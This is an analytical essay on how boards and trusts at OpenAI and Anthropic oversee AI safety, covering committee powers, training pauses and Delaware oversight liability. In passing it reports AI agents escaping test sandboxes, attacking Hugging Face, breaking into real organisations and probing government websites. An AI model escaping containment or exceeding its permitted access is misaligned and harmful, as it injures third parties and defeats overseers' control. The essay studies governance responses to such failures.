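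Such a check works only for incidents that somebody has recorded, and OpenAI has published no sign that the team in May wrote a report. The culture further down the company therefore matters as much as the committee's own habits. David Robinson, who led work on safety transparency at OpenAI until the autumn of 2026, has argued that the company fixes problems only when they emerge (Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken*). If he is right, its directors will mostly receive accounts of failures that have already happened. To get earlier warnings, they would have to ask for reports of near misses and make sure that nobody suffers for sending them.

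## Whether a board can act on what it learns

A director who discovers that an assurance was false still has to get the company to do something about it. A board's formal power is what the law, the charter and the company's contracts allow it to do, such as vetoing a release or dismissing the chief executive. Its practical power depends on whether staff, investors and business partners go along with its decision. In November 2023 OpenAI's directors used their formal power to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, but agreed to reinstate him within five days after staff and investors objected.

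### Five days in November 2023

On November 17, 2023, four of the six directors of OpenAI's nonprofit dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid in his communications" with the board. The four were Ilya Sutskever, Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo. The other two directors were Altman and Greg Brockman, who lost his position as chair and resigned from the company that evening.

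OpenAI's board was clearly entitled to fire Altman. TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes* explains that OpenAI's directors had no fiduciary duty to increase shareholders' profits, under a structure that Altman had helped design. Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor, had no seat on the board and learned of the firing only shortly before the public did.

Talks about bringing Altman back failed over the weekend, and on Sunday night the directors appointed Emmett Shear, a former head of the streaming site Twitch, as interim chief executive. Within hours, Microsoft announced that Altman and Brockman would join it to lead a new AI research team. On Monday more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to follow them unless the board reinstated Altman and resigned. According to the letter, Microsoft had assured the employees it had jobs for everyone.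 The signers included Mira Murati, whom the board had made interim chief executive on Friday, and Sutskever, who said he regretted his part in the dismissal.

Late on Tuesday, OpenAI announced an agreement for Altman to return. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, while D'Angelo stayed and two new directors joined him.

Microsoft's offer to hire OpenAI's employees was probably the main reason the board lost. It let them leave together and continue the same work, whereas many might have hesitated to resign if that had meant losing their colleagues and their access to large amounts of computing power. Employees also had money at stake, because investors had been preparing to buy some of their shares at a price that valued OpenAI at more than $80 billion, and the sale was unlikely to go ahead if the company fell apart.

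The staff letter also complained that the directors had told executives that letting the company be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission". The directors may have been right in principle, because the nonprofit existed to benefit humanity, not to keep a company alive. But destroying OpenAI wouldn't have stopped its research, because the same people would have continued it at Microsoft without a nonprofit overseeing them.

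The directors also made their position worse by not showing the staff their evidence. According to *OpenAI #16*, Mowshowitz's summary of a long New Yorker article from April 2026, Sutskever assembled 70 pages of internal messages to show why Altman and Brockman shouldn't be running OpenAI. He was afraid of Altman and sent the pages to other directors as disappearing messages. Without this evidence, the staff had to choose between a chief executive they knew and an accusation without details. Meanwhile, Altman was running what he called a "sort of government-in-exile" from his house and spending more than 12 hours a day on calls. Altman says that he first meant to accept the dismissal and that others fought it, which doesn't fit the New Yorker's account very well.

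### What each side concluded

The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to review the dismissal, and OpenAI published a summary of the findings on March 8, 2024, the day Altman rejoined the board. The firm concluded that the old board had acted within its broad discretion, but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal. It attributed the dismissal to a breakdown of trust. It also found that the directors had not expected to destabilise the company, and that they had acted quickly, without a full inquiry, advance warning to the main people affected or a chance for Altman to respond.

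The summary is hard to assess because OpenAI did not publish the underlying report and the client was the board that had replaced the directors under review. The finding that the old board had acted within its discretion is more credible because it did not help Altman.

In an interview with the Swiss broadcaster SRF (*Ex-Verwaltungsrätin von OpenAI Helen Toner über Folgen von KI*), Toner said the directors dismissed Altman because they could no longer trust him to keep them informed. She wants companies to disclose how they make decisions, and independent auditors to check whether they do what they claim. So she seems to have concluded that even a board with the legal power to dismiss anyone needs outside help.

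Altman's defenders tend to blame the board's defeat on the directors' haste, and the directors' sympathisers blame it on the money employees stood to lose. Both explanations are probably right. If the directors had prepared a successor who would stay and had given staff their reasons on the first day, they might have kept enough people to hold out. But even a well-argued case probably would not have persuaded most employees to give up a large payment and a popular leader.

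Later boards can learn from this that dismissing the chief executive is a poor response to a safety problem, except as a last resort. Staff give up much less if the board instead orders them to postpone a release or stop a training run, because they can obey and keep their jobs, colleagues and equity.

### What the attorneys general secured

When OpenAI created its Safety and Security Committee in May 2024, the committee could only make recommendations to the full board (OpenAI, 2024). By September, it had the authority to delay a release until safety concerns had been addressed, according to OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024).

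The committee's authority became part of an agreement with Delaware and California in October 2025 over OpenAI's proposed restructuring. The two states' attorneys general agreed not to object, subject to conditions. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) explains that Delaware's attorney general represents the beneficiaries of a nonprofit, which in OpenAI's case means "all of humanity".

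OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee had to remain a committee of the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, and not move to the company, OpenAI Group. Its chair, Zico Kolter, cannot be a director of the Group, but he can attend all meetings of the Group's board and its committees, and must receive any safety information that its directors receive. The committee can require the company to reduce a risk, including by halting a release, even if OpenAI's own thresholds would allow the release.

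The Group's directors may consider only the mission when they decide safety and security issues. A director deciding whether to delay a model for three months should therefore ignore the lost revenue. But the effect of this rule depends on which decisions count as safety decisions. If executives present the speed of testing as a scheduling matter, directors might think they can consider revenue. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that criticised the restructuring, points out that OpenAI has not publicly explained how it interprets the phrase "safety and security".

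The best evidence that the committee uses its power is Kolter's testimony at the Musk trial in May 2026. He said that the committee had twice formally requested a delay to a model, that its requests for more information had delayed other models, and that nobody had pushed back. This is encouraging, but it would be stronger evidence if the public knew how long the delays lasted, because a company can accept a three-day delay much more easily than a three-month one.

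### Whether the committee can stop a training run

The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July were under test, and the model that did most of the damage was never meant for release, so a power to halt releases would not have stopped it. The wording of the October 2025 terms determines whether the committee could have ordered an end to the tests.

The broader reading has good support. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the committee oversees safety practices "with respect to model development and deployment", and development naturally includes training and testing. A contract between the Foundation and the Group must also give the committee "an effective approval right" over the Group's actions relating to safety and security. Since the committee may require measures "up to and including" halting a release, it may arguably also require a lesser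 one, such as pausing a test for a week.

The same document also supports a narrower reading, in which the authority covers releases but not training runs. The only halt it mentions is halting a release, and its comparison with risk thresholds concerns whether they would "permit" a release. The approval right must be "consistent with current practice", meaning the practice before the restructuring. OpenAI's September 2024 description of that practice mentions briefings on major releases and the authority to delay them, but not approval of training runs.

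OpenAI's Preparedness Framework also fits the narrower reading. Senior managers can approve or reject recommendations from the company's internal Safety Advisory Group, and the SSC "provides oversight of these decisions". Management also decides whether the safeguards for a Critical model in development are sufficient. Not For Private Gain adds that OpenAI had not updated the framework since April 2025, so the framework did not mention the committee's power to require safety measures.

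The contract would probably settle the question, but OpenAI has not published it. For instance, "approval" could mean that the company must ask before it starts something, or only that the committee may object. Under the first reading, OpenAI could not have restarted its hacking tests on July 7 until the committee had answered. Under the second, it could have restarted them unless the committee heard about the plan in time to object.

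The Group's board can also stop a training run under its ordinary legal authority over the company, and the Foundation can replace that board. Since nearly all the directors sit on both boards, a majority that wanted to stop a run could meet as the Group's board and order the stop. The committee's own power matters when its members want to stop a release or a training run and most of the directors don't. It can then block a release by itself, but to stop a training run it may have to persuade a board that includes Altman.

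A committee also needs staff to help it decide. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation had staff dedicated to overseeing the company, although it had hired several people to give away money. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the company "ensures safety" and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization". The agreement with California requires the company to provide the staff and resources the Foundation reasonably needs, and the Foundation's board decides what those are if the two disagree. So if the committee lacks staff, that is at least partly the Foundation's choice.

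California's terms also required that, within a year, a second director besides Kolter serve only on the Foundation's board. The two directors who joined in July 2026 sit on both boards, and each runs a company that is an OpenAI customer. Paul Christiano joined the Foundation's board in September, which would satisfy the condition as long as he does not also join the Group's board.

### Who can overrule whom at Anthropic

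Anthropic has divided control between a trust and its founders. The registration statement that Anthropic filed on October 26, 2026, before it went public, describes five classes of shares:

| Class | Holder | Voting rights |
|---|---|---|
| T | Long-Term Benefit Trust | Generally elects and removes the Class T directors, who hold a majority of the authorised board seats |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the votes on general stockholder matters, including the election of the other directors |
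| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters |
| A | Public investors, founders and others | One vote per share |
| N | Mainly strategic business partners | None, unless the law requires it |

Classes T, F and E carry votes but no right to the company's profits. The trustees therefore don't become richer if Anthropic releases a model early, but the founders do, through their ordinary (Class A) shares. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* lists about 240 million of these shares for each founder, or 1.7 billion in total. They also carry votes, so the founders' total share of the general vote is above 50.1%.

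Each continuing founder has one vote on how to use the Class F share, and a majority decides. Dario Amodei therefore needs the agreement of three of the other six, who include his sister Daniela, the company's president.

The trust cannot give orders to anyone who works at Anthropic. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* notes that the trust has no direct power to dismiss the chief executive and has to act through the directors it elects. When Anthropic announced that Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, was becoming a trustee, it called the trust "a check on how Anthropic develops and deploys AI". The trust is a check on the directors who oversee the people developing AI, so it acts more slowly than that description suggests.

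Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders can overrule Anthropic's trust if the employees side with them, and that the trust will run the company once enough founders have left. He thinks the trust still looks like a body for good governance rather than AI safety. Under Anthropic's original 2023 design, a large enough supermajority of stockholders could also change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. Anthropic presented this as a way to correct mistakes in an untested structure, which is sensible, but it means the trust's independence has always had a limit.

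### A dispute between the trust and the founders

In a hypothetical case, an Anthropic agent escapes from a test in 2027. The trustees want the company to pause its largest training run for three months, but the founders think two weeks would be enough.

The trustees start by talking to the directors they have elected. If one of the trust's four board seats is vacant, as in October 2026, the vote could be tied three to three. A tied motion fails, so the run would continue. The trust would have to fill the vacancy before it could win by four votes to three, and finding a suitable director during a crisis may take weeks.

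The directors whom the trust elects also owe their duties to Anthropic, and don't have to vote as the trustees wish. If one of them finds the founders' argument more convincing, the proposal to halt fails again. The trustees can remove that director and elect another, but this takes more time and looks bad, because they would be dismissing someone for exercising independent judgement.

If the trust gets its four votes, the board can order the halt, and the same four directors can dismiss Dario Amodei if he refuses. The founders cannot use their Class F share to remove the trust's directors, so their only remaining option is to get the employees' support. If Mowshowitz is right about the filing, the founders and employees together could formally overrule the trust. They could also threaten to leave, as OpenAI's staff did in 2023.

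The trust would probably win if it had filled its seats and the staff were divided or on its side, and would probably lose if the staff supported the founders. Anthropic's employees have some formal power as well as practical power, but they would likely decide the outcome even without the formal power.

TIME reported that after Altman's dismissal, Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, told worried investors and clients that the same thing couldn't happen at Anthropic. That claim was easier to defend in 2023, when the trust did not yet elect most of the directors. Today four directors could dismiss the chief executive as suddenly as OpenAI's four did. A board that cares about safety should probably want that power, and should probably prepare the staff better than OpenAI's board did.

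Two other arrangements affect who sits on the board. Because the independent trust controls a majority of the seats, Nasdaq's rules exempt Anthropic from having an independent nominating committee. Reuters reports that the company has used the exemption to put a manager, Daniela Amodei, on its nominating committee, where she can help choose directors. Once most of the founders have left and the Class F share is gone, the board will divide into three groups with staggered three-year terms, which will make it harder for outsiders to take it over quickly.

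### Founders' votes at other developers

Founders at three other developers have more direct control. Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Meta, holds about 60% of its votes through shares with ten votes each. Larry Page and Sergey Brin together hold just over half the votes at Alphabet, Google's parent company. SpaceX, which owns xAI, concentrated power in Elon Musk's hands when it went public, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*.

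Meta's board can legally dismiss Zuckerberg, but he could then use his votes to replace the directors who dismissed him. SpaceX's board cannot dismiss Musk, because under the terms in the company's IPO filing, only Class B shareholders can remove him as chief executive, and he controls that class. At both companies, a director who wants a halt therefore has to persuade the person it would restrict. Alphabet is a little different because Page and Brin no longer manage the company and could support its board against its chief executive. None of the three companies has a body like the trust or the Foundation, whose members have no shares and can choose directors.

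The Straits Times reports that Meta pushed back for years against activist shareholders who raised children's safety at its annual meetings. The activists couldn't win a vote on the issue because one person controlled most of the votes. In August 2026, Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns about children's safety.

A founder with full control can also stop a project faster than any committee, since nobody can overrule him. This works well if he is careful and well informed, but if he isn't, the board can do very little.

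### When companies did stop

OpenAI stopped some of its work several times in 2026. Right after the Hugging Face incident, it paused its most advanced models in research systems where they could run code or use tools with internet access, and it later examined each kind of work separately before restarting it. On August 7 it told Axios that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra and was pausing internal work on the model that did not meet stricter security requirements (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). That summer it also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models intended for release. It kept its largest planned run on hold for longer and restarted it on August 28.

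Management appears to have made these decisions. Altman announced the August pause himself, writing that "we always said we would take action" if capabilities outstripped safety (ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Slows Down AI Training After Cybersecurity Concerns Over New Model* (2026)). OpenAI's long statement of August 18 described the engineering changes in detail but mentioned neither the board nor the SSC. The committee may have been consulted, or may even have asked for the pause, but OpenAI would have had good reason to say so if it wanted credit for its governance.

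OpenAI wrote that the pauses caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", and a significant amount of its work was still waiting for more secure systems on August 18. Not For Private Gain objects that the Preparedness Framework contained no specific safeguards for the Critical level, although OpenAI had planned to add them before any model reached that level. The company therefore had to work out what "safe enough to resume" meant while under pressure to resume.

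OpenAI paused again in September when, according to the Associated Press, it stopped training its latest models after agents had probed US government websites, and said it would resume only once it was confident in additional safeguards. The same month, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because of the model's behaviour in internal tests. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, explained that decision to the press, which again suggests that management made it. The cancellation is probably the most impressive of the three decisions, because OpenAI gave up a finished product even though it was not responding to an attack on another company.

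Anthropic wrote in August that it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks after finding that its models had broken into real organisations during tests. It too presented the pause as the company's own decision, not one ordered by its board or trust. Six months earlier, Anthropic had given up its general pledge to pause, so this pause was voluntary. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's filing makes clear that the company won't slow AI development alone and wants the industry to act together.

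These cases show that developers can stop expensive work, which many critics had doubted, but they are much weaker evidence that boards can make them stop. The executives themselves thought the pauses necessary, so nobody had to be overruled. A board's power matters when the directors want a halt and the executives want to continue. The only public examples of that at either company since 2023 are the SSC's two formal requests for a delay.

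The boards' power may have worked without anyone using it. An executive who expects the committee to demand a pause may announce one first, and to outsiders this would look like a voluntary decision. The committee's minutes could show which it was. If its members had already asked for a pause, or had set conditions for the restart on August 28, the case for OpenAI's governance would be much stronger. If they learned of the pause and the restart only afterwards, their power over training would be mostly theoretical.

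The decision to restart work may test a board better than the decision to pause it. After an attack on another company, almost everyone agrees that some work must stop. A few weeks later, the pause has become more costly, people are less alarmed, and those who want to resume are usually the ones who know most about the repairs. A board could sensibly let the staff on duty decide when to pause, as OpenAI's new alert rules do, and require the committee's consent before a large run restarts.

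Christiano may well want longer pauses than management does. At a public lecture in November, he said there was a "maybe 20 percent" chance that within a year AI misalignment would leave people dead, enslaved or otherwise unable to live normally. In September he had put the chance of losing control of AI over the next year at only 4%, although the November estimate covered a wider range of outcomes. Wilkins (2026), in *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be “Dead or Enslaved”*, wonders why somebody who believes this would not spend every waking hour trying to shut the systems down.

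A single director may not be able to act alone on what the board learns. If Christiano stays, he has one vote, and if he resigned, the Foundation could give his seat to someone less worried. He could persuade a majority of the SSC to delay a release, and the attorneys general's terms would support him even if the model had passed every threshold. To stop a training run, he might also need the support of most of the full board, and then need enough of OpenAI's researchers to accept the decision and stay.

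## When directors are liable for failing to oversee

Directors who accept a false assurance, or who learn that it is false and do nothing, rarely have to pay damages. Delaware's main remedy is the Caremark claim, a claim that directors failed in bad faith to oversee their company. Stockholders usually bring it in a derivative suit, on the company's behalf. If OpenAI's directors lost such a suit over the July breach, any damages would go to OpenAI, not to Hugging Face.

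### What a claimant has to show

The claim is named after Caremark International, a healthcare company that paid about $250 million after prosecutors accused it of paying doctors to refer patients. In 1996 the Delaware Court of Chancery approved a settlement in which the directors paid nothing. But the judge wrote that directors must try in good faith to make sure they receive information about the company's compliance with the law.

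The Delaware Supreme Court adopted this duty in *Stone v. Ritter* (2006) and made it part of the duty of loyalty. AmSouth, a bank, had paid $50 million over its failure to report suspicious transactions. Its directors won because they had set up a reasonable reporting system and had seen no sign that it was failing.

A claimant can argue that the directors utterly failed to set up any board-level reporting system (a missing-system claim), or that they had one and consciously ignored the warnings it produced (an ignored-warning claim). Both claims require that the directors knew they were not doing their job.

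Directors are not liable for carelessness alone, even if it is extreme. Delaware allows a company's charter to free directors from paying damages for breaching the duty of care, and most large companies have such a clause. A charter can't do the same for disloyalty, which includes bad faith. Judges also worry about hindsight, since almost any decision looks foolish after a disaster. Few people would join the board of a risky business if they had to pay for every accident.

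Suppose a director reads that agents have reached the internet and wrongly assumes that a software patch has solved the problem. That director may be negligent but is not acting in bad faith. A second director, who suspects the agents are still reaching the internet but avoids asking because the answer might delay a launch, probably is acting in bad faith. The two may have behaved identically, so claimants usually have to infer bad faith from the company's records.

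Stockholders also have to do this early. The claim belongs to the company, so its board would normally decide whether to sue. To bypass the board, a stockholder must show with specific facts that a majority of the directors couldn't judge the matter impartially, usually because they face a substantial likelihood of liability themselves. The original Caremark opinion, which Mondaq quotes, called a failure-of-oversight claim "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law".

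### From ice cream to aircraft

Claimants' prospects improved with *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019). The case concerned Blue Bell, an ice cream maker whose products had caused a listeria outbreak that killed three people. The company recalled everything it had sold. According to Mondaq, inspections had allegedly found increasingly severe problems, but there was no record that the board had discussed them.

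Blue Bell argued that it had complied with food-safety regulations. This defense failed because, as Jones Day's *Delaware Supreme Court Reinforces Directors’ Oversight Obligations on Mission-Critical Subjects* (2019) explains, a company can nominally follow the rules while its directors monitor nothing. Food safety was also central to an ice cream maker, and the court expected the board to have some way of monitoring it. As Foley & Lardner's *Delaware Supreme Court’s Marchand Decision Creates Challenges for Directors* points out, Blue Bell was privately held, so a company can't avoid these claims by staying private.

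In February 2026, the Blue Bell case became the first Caremark claim to reach trial, according to Bloomberg Law's *Blue Bell Trial Is Landmark Test for Corporate Liability* (2026). Earlier claims that survived dismissal had often settled, and one against directors of the drug distributor Cencora settled for $111 million. After the trial ended, Bloomberg Law's *Chancery Gets Curveball in Novel Caremark Trial* (2026) described a win for the directors as highly probable, although their testimony had raised doubts about how warnings reached them.

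Two cases against Boeing's directors show more clearly which facts matter, because the same judge, Morgan Zurn, decided both. The earlier case followed two 737 MAX crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, that killed 346 people. Flight software that relied on a single sensor had pushed the planes' noses down. In *In re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation*, Zurn (2021) allowed both a missing-system claim and an ignored-warning claim to proceed.

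At this stage a judge assumes that the stockholders' factual allegations are true. On those facts, no board committee was responsible for airplane safety, and the internal body that handled safety complaints had no link to the board. In the summer of 2018, a manager at the 737 factory wrote that he was hesitant to put his family on a Boeing plane. Some employee complaints reached senior management, but none reached the directors.

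The claim that directors ignored warnings concerned the months between the crashes, as The D&O Diary's *Del. Court Substantially Denies Boeing Duty of Oversight Claim Dismissal Motion* (2021) explains. A week after the first crash, the chief executive sent the directors a half-page email that called the fleet safe and did not mention the software. When the Wall Street Journal reported that Boeing had withheld information about the software, he told them that the article was "categorically false". The directors had his assurance, but the crash and the newspaper report contradicted it.

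Boeing settled that case for $237.5 million and promised to reform its board. In January 2024, a panel called a door plug blew off a Boeing plane at 15,000 feet, causing minor injuries. Workers had removed four bolts for a repair and never put them back. Stockholders sued again, and Zurn (2026) dismissed the case, *In re The Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation*, on August 13, 2026.

This time the directors had received a great deal of information. The Aerospace Safety Committee, which Boeing had created under the settlement, met at least 23 times between January 2022 and July 2024. The stockholders' list of reports they considered red flags filled 95 pages. Many of these reports described ordinary business risks, such as an inexperienced workforce after the pandemic. Some mentioned regulators' inquiries without showing that the directors knew what the inquiries were about. Others, such as reports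 of debris left inside aircraft, had no established connection with the missing bolts.

The reports about "stamping", in which employees wrongly certify that a manufacturing step is complete, were harder to dismiss. In 2023 management told the board's Audit Committee that the problem had stayed steady since 2021 and that its efforts had not yet meaningfully reduced it. Zurn still saw this as a risk that management was addressing, not a warning that the directors had ignored. She worried that under the stockholders' theory, thorough reporting would become evidence of disloyalty.

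That concern is reasonable, because directors who can be sued over every report will want fewer of them. But limiting liability for this reason also means that directors can read for years that a problem isn't improving and face little legal risk, provided management keeps trying. Boeing's reforms protected its directors in court but did not prevent bolts from going missing on one of its planes.

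Lawyers disagree about how much the ruling changed. *Boeing Decision Appears to Narrow Potential Caremark Liability for Directors and Officers* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance) suggests that it narrowed liability. Nelles, Traps and colleagues, whose firm defended the directors, say in *Delaware Court of Chancery Reinforces Limits on Oversight Liability* that it reinforced existing limits. The facts of the two cases differ so much that the 2021 case would probably end the same way today.

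### Business risk and breaking the law

In dismissing the 2026 case, Zurn relied on a distinction from earlier decisions between overseeing business risk and overseeing compliance with the law. Directors have wide discretion over business risk, such as how quickly to build aircraft or how much to spend on training, but they may not knowingly break the law, even if the fine would cost less than complying. In a 2011 case against the directors of Massey Energy, a coal company, the court inferred bad faith from allegations that the chief executive knowingly flouted mine-safety laws to cut costs.

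Cybersecurity cases show how this could help an AI developer. In 2022 the Court of Chancery dismissed an oversight claim against the directors of SolarWinds, a software company that hackers had broken into. The court reasoned that directors may decide how much effort to put into preventing crimes by outsiders, unless a statute or regulation requires more. OpenAI's directors could make the same argument about sandboxes and monitors. The comparison is imperfect because outsiders hacked SolarWinds, whereas OpenAI's own models attacked another company.

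Statutes that make safety frameworks binding could weaken this defence. California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to write, publish and comply with a framework for managing catastrophic risk, including risk from internal use. Suppose a developer commits in its framework to run a model only if automated monitors cover every test. Executives then tell the board that the monitors cover 70% of tests and ask to proceed anyway. Without a statute, directors who approved the request could defend it as a business decision, but under SB 53 they would be knowingly approving a violation of the law.

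The framework's wording would matter a lot. If it requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" a risk, as OpenAI's does, directors can honestly believe that weak safeguards are sufficient. A number or a deadline is much harder to argue about. Because SB 53 concerns catastrophic risk, a developer could also argue that lesser containment failures fall outside it.

More specific laws could also protect directors. Mondaq notes that AI rules are so fragmented that directors have no baseline of compliance they can meet and feel confident they have done enough. If a statute required, for example, a quarterly report to the board on every escape from a sandbox, careful directors would know what to ask for, and it would be easier to show that other directors had not asked.

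### How the test might apply to the Hugging Face breach

The table compares what the public knows about OpenAI with the facts of the two Boeing cases. It is not a prediction of how a court would rule.

| | Boeing before the 2018–19 crashes (as alleged) | Boeing before the 2024 blowout | OpenAI before the July 2026 breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Committee responsible for safety | None | Aerospace Safety Committee | Safety and Security Committee of the Foundation's board |
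| Safety at board meetings | Not a regular item | Discussed at every meeting | Not public |
| Staff concerns | No route to the board | Regular updates on the reporting programme | Compliance could pass them to the committee |
| Warnings before the accident | Complaints did not reach the board | Extensive reports on general risks | No evidence that the directors received them |

To bring a missing-system claim, a stockholder would have to argue that OpenAI's committee was not monitoring the risk that mattered. The briefings OpenAI promised the committee in 2024 covered major releases, not internal research models. Before the crashes, Boeing's Audit Committee similarly handled risk in general but not airplane safety. The stockholder would also argue that containing agents is as central to an AI developer as food safety is to an ice cream maker.

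The directors would reply that the law lets them design their own oversight system, and that a gap in a system is far from an utter failure to have one. The committee oversaw development as well as deployment, and a professor of machine learning chaired it. This defence looks stronger on the public facts, but it would be weaker if the minutes showed that the committee had never asked about internal tests.

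An ignored-warning claim has a more basic problem, because nothing public shows that any director heard about the warning signs OpenAI's staff noticed before the breach. Directors can't consciously ignore a warning they never received, so the poor escalation that helped make the breach possible also protects them from this claim. A missing-system claim is supposed to prevent boards from benefiting from ignorance, but it may not cover a company that has a system but whose system fails to pass on the important warning.

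If the claimant could prove that directors had received the May warning, the rest of the case would be easier than it was for Boeing's stockholders in 2026, because a red flag must resemble the harm that followed. Agents already reaching the internet without permission resemble the July breach much more closely than debris in an aircraft resembles missing bolts.

The period after the breach could give a claimant a better case, as the months between the crashes did at Boeing. By July 21 the committee knew that agents had broken into another company. In September OpenAI paused training after agents probed US government websites. A claimant would have to find out whether any of the probing happened after the directors learned of the breach, and what the directors had done to check the repairs.

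OpenAI would point to its pauses, new monitors and regular briefings. Delaware courts generally don't treat a failed attempt to fix a problem as bad faith. Bloomberg Law reported that a claim over sexual harassment at McDonald's failed because its board had tried to improve the workplace. To overcome this defense, a claimant would need evidence that the directors knew the fixes weren't working and chose not to act.

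Executives have oversight duties too. In January 2026 the Court of Chancery allowed claims to proceed against directors and officers of eXp World Holdings, a real-estate company. Mondaq reports that the chief executive allegedly concealed reports of sexual assault instead of passing them to the board. An OpenAI executive who deliberately hid a serious warning from directors could face a similar claim, but one who withheld it because they honestly thought it unimportant probably would not. In both Boeing cases, the claims against officers failed because the stockholders had not shown that the board was unable to decide for itself whether to sue the officers.

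### The records a claimant would need

Stockholders can request certain company records under section 220 of Delaware's corporation law before they sue. For the Hugging Face breach, the most useful records would be the committee's minutes and briefing papers from May to July, any messages to directors about agents leaving their sandboxes, and the record of who approved the restart on July 7. Stockholders would also want to know whether directors had asked how the company tested its containment.

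Missing records can count against directors. Weil's *Boeing Decision Underscores Need for Board Oversight* (2021) quotes the court's view that, if the documents a company produces contain no helpful evidence on a point, it is reasonable to infer that none exists. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Weil Gotshal Discusses Boeing Decision and Board Oversight of Product Safety Risks* (2021) therefore advises boards to document their oversight in records they can give to stockholders. Directors who respond to lawsuits by writing less about safety may lose their best evidence that they tried to oversee it.

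In 2025 Delaware made it harder for stockholders to get informal records by limiting most requests to formal board materials, which rarely include the chat messages in which engineers first discuss a problem. Bloomberg Law described the legislation as a direct response to the growing number of oversight claims. The limit particularly hurts an AI company's stockholders if the main question is what happened to a warning before it reached the board.

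### Who could bring a claim

OpenAI Group and Anthropic are public benefit corporations, and Delaware limits who can sue to enforce their directors' duty to balance profit with the public benefit. In an unlisted company, the shareholders who sue must together own at least 2% of the shares, or roughly $10 billion worth if the company is valued at $500 billion. In a listed company, they must own 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. Anthropic's stock market debut therefore made such a suit possible for far more investors.

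The statute applies this threshold to suits about the balancing duty. A Caremark claim rests on the directors' loyalty to the company, so a smaller stockholder could argue that the threshold doesn't apply. But to sue, a stockholder generally must have owned shares when the alleged wrong happened. People who first bought Anthropic shares in November 2026 therefore couldn't normally sue over its directors' oversight of the incidents earlier that year.

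The OpenAI Foundation easily meets the threshold but is unlikely to sue, since it would be suing most of its own directors. Large outside investors could sue, but they may have little interest in a lawsuit that lowers the value of their shares.

People harmed by a public benefit corporation can't sue its directors merely because its charter promises to benefit the public. Hugging Face and the Australian agency that runs Medicare would have to rely on other laws, and would normally sue the company rather than its board.

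The Foundation has no stockholders, so the attorneys general of Delaware and California can act on behalf of the public it is supposed to benefit. They don't need to own shares, and they can demand information that a private claimant would struggle to obtain. They are also better suited to bring claims against the Safety and Security Committee, because it is part of the Foundation. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, isn't a director of the Group, so a Group stockholder could not sue him for breaching a Group director's duties.

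An attorney general might also be better able to rebut the business-risk defence. Judges usually defer to directors because weighing risk against profit is their job, but the terms of the 2025 restructuring forbid the Group's directors from considering profit in decisions about safety and security. If the minutes showed that directors had approved a risky test to protect revenue, the usual argument for deference would be much weaker.

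### AI cases so far

Bongiorno, Perla and Lewis (2026) reported in the legal news service Law360 in May that no Delaware court had decided a Caremark claim over a failure to oversee AI risk. Lawyers at the firm Akerman, in Law360's *Operational AI Washing*, also found no final decision, but thought earlier cases gave boards a blueprint. The Boeing ruling in August clarified the general test but did not address AI.

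Stockholders have sued over AI, but over harms other than a developer losing control of a model. Law360's *Alphabet Board Accused Of Ignoring 'Blazing Red' AI Flags* describes a derivative suit in a California federal court alleging that Alphabet's directors ignored signs that the company was misleading the public and unlawfully training models on creative works, images and voiceprints. A derivative suit involving DoubleVerify, which measures online advertising, also doesn't concern loss of control.

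The Alphabet claimants have an advantage that someone suing over the Hugging Face breach would lack, because they can rely on existing copyright and biometric-privacy laws and allege that Alphabet already faces a "tidal wave of litigation" under them. Directors are very unlikely to miss a lawsuit against their own company, but a note about agents using a message board may never leave the team that wrote it.

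## When a false safety assurance breaks the law

Caremark claims concern how directors supervise a company, while other laws cover what the company tells people. Several of those laws apply even if everyone was honest. A developer that tells customers its test environments are secure when they aren't may have broken the law even if no director saw a warning.

### What a claimant has to show

A claimant or regulator must generally identify a statement that could be checked, prove that it was false or misleading when the company made it, and give a reason to think it mattered to the people who heard it. Some laws also require proof that the company knew the statement was false or was reckless about whether it was true.

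Vague assurances such as "we take safety seriously" usually don't break the law, because no fact could prove them false. Lawyers call such statements puffery, and courts assume that reasonable people give them little weight. A single unmonitored test, however, would disprove the claim that "our monitors cover every internal test". Many developers' statements fall somewhere in between. "Robust monitoring" has no agreed meaning, but a company that did no monitoring at all could hardly defend the phrase.

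A company can also mislead people with a true statement. Suppose a developer reports that its monitors detected no escapes in June, but omits that the monitors covered only a fifth of its tests. Readers would reasonably assume the result applied to all the tests. In *Omnicare* (2015), a case about statements to investors, the US Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion can also be misleading if the company omits important facts about its basis. An executive who writes "we believe our sandboxes are secure" implies that somebody has tested them, and if nobody has, the statement could mislead.

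Whether a statement matters depends on the audience. Someone choosing a chatbot probably cares whether it gives dangerous advice, but may not care how the company isolates its research models. An investor might care a great deal about that isolation, because a breach can lead to lawsuits and a halt in training.

The knowledge requirement would matter greatly in a case like OpenAI's. An executive who called the sandboxes isolated in June 2026 might well have believed it, even though some staff had already seen agents reach the internet. If a law requires knowledge, the company's poor internal reporting could protect it, much as it protects directors from a claim that they ignored warnings. Other laws make the company responsible for the false statement whatever the executive believed.

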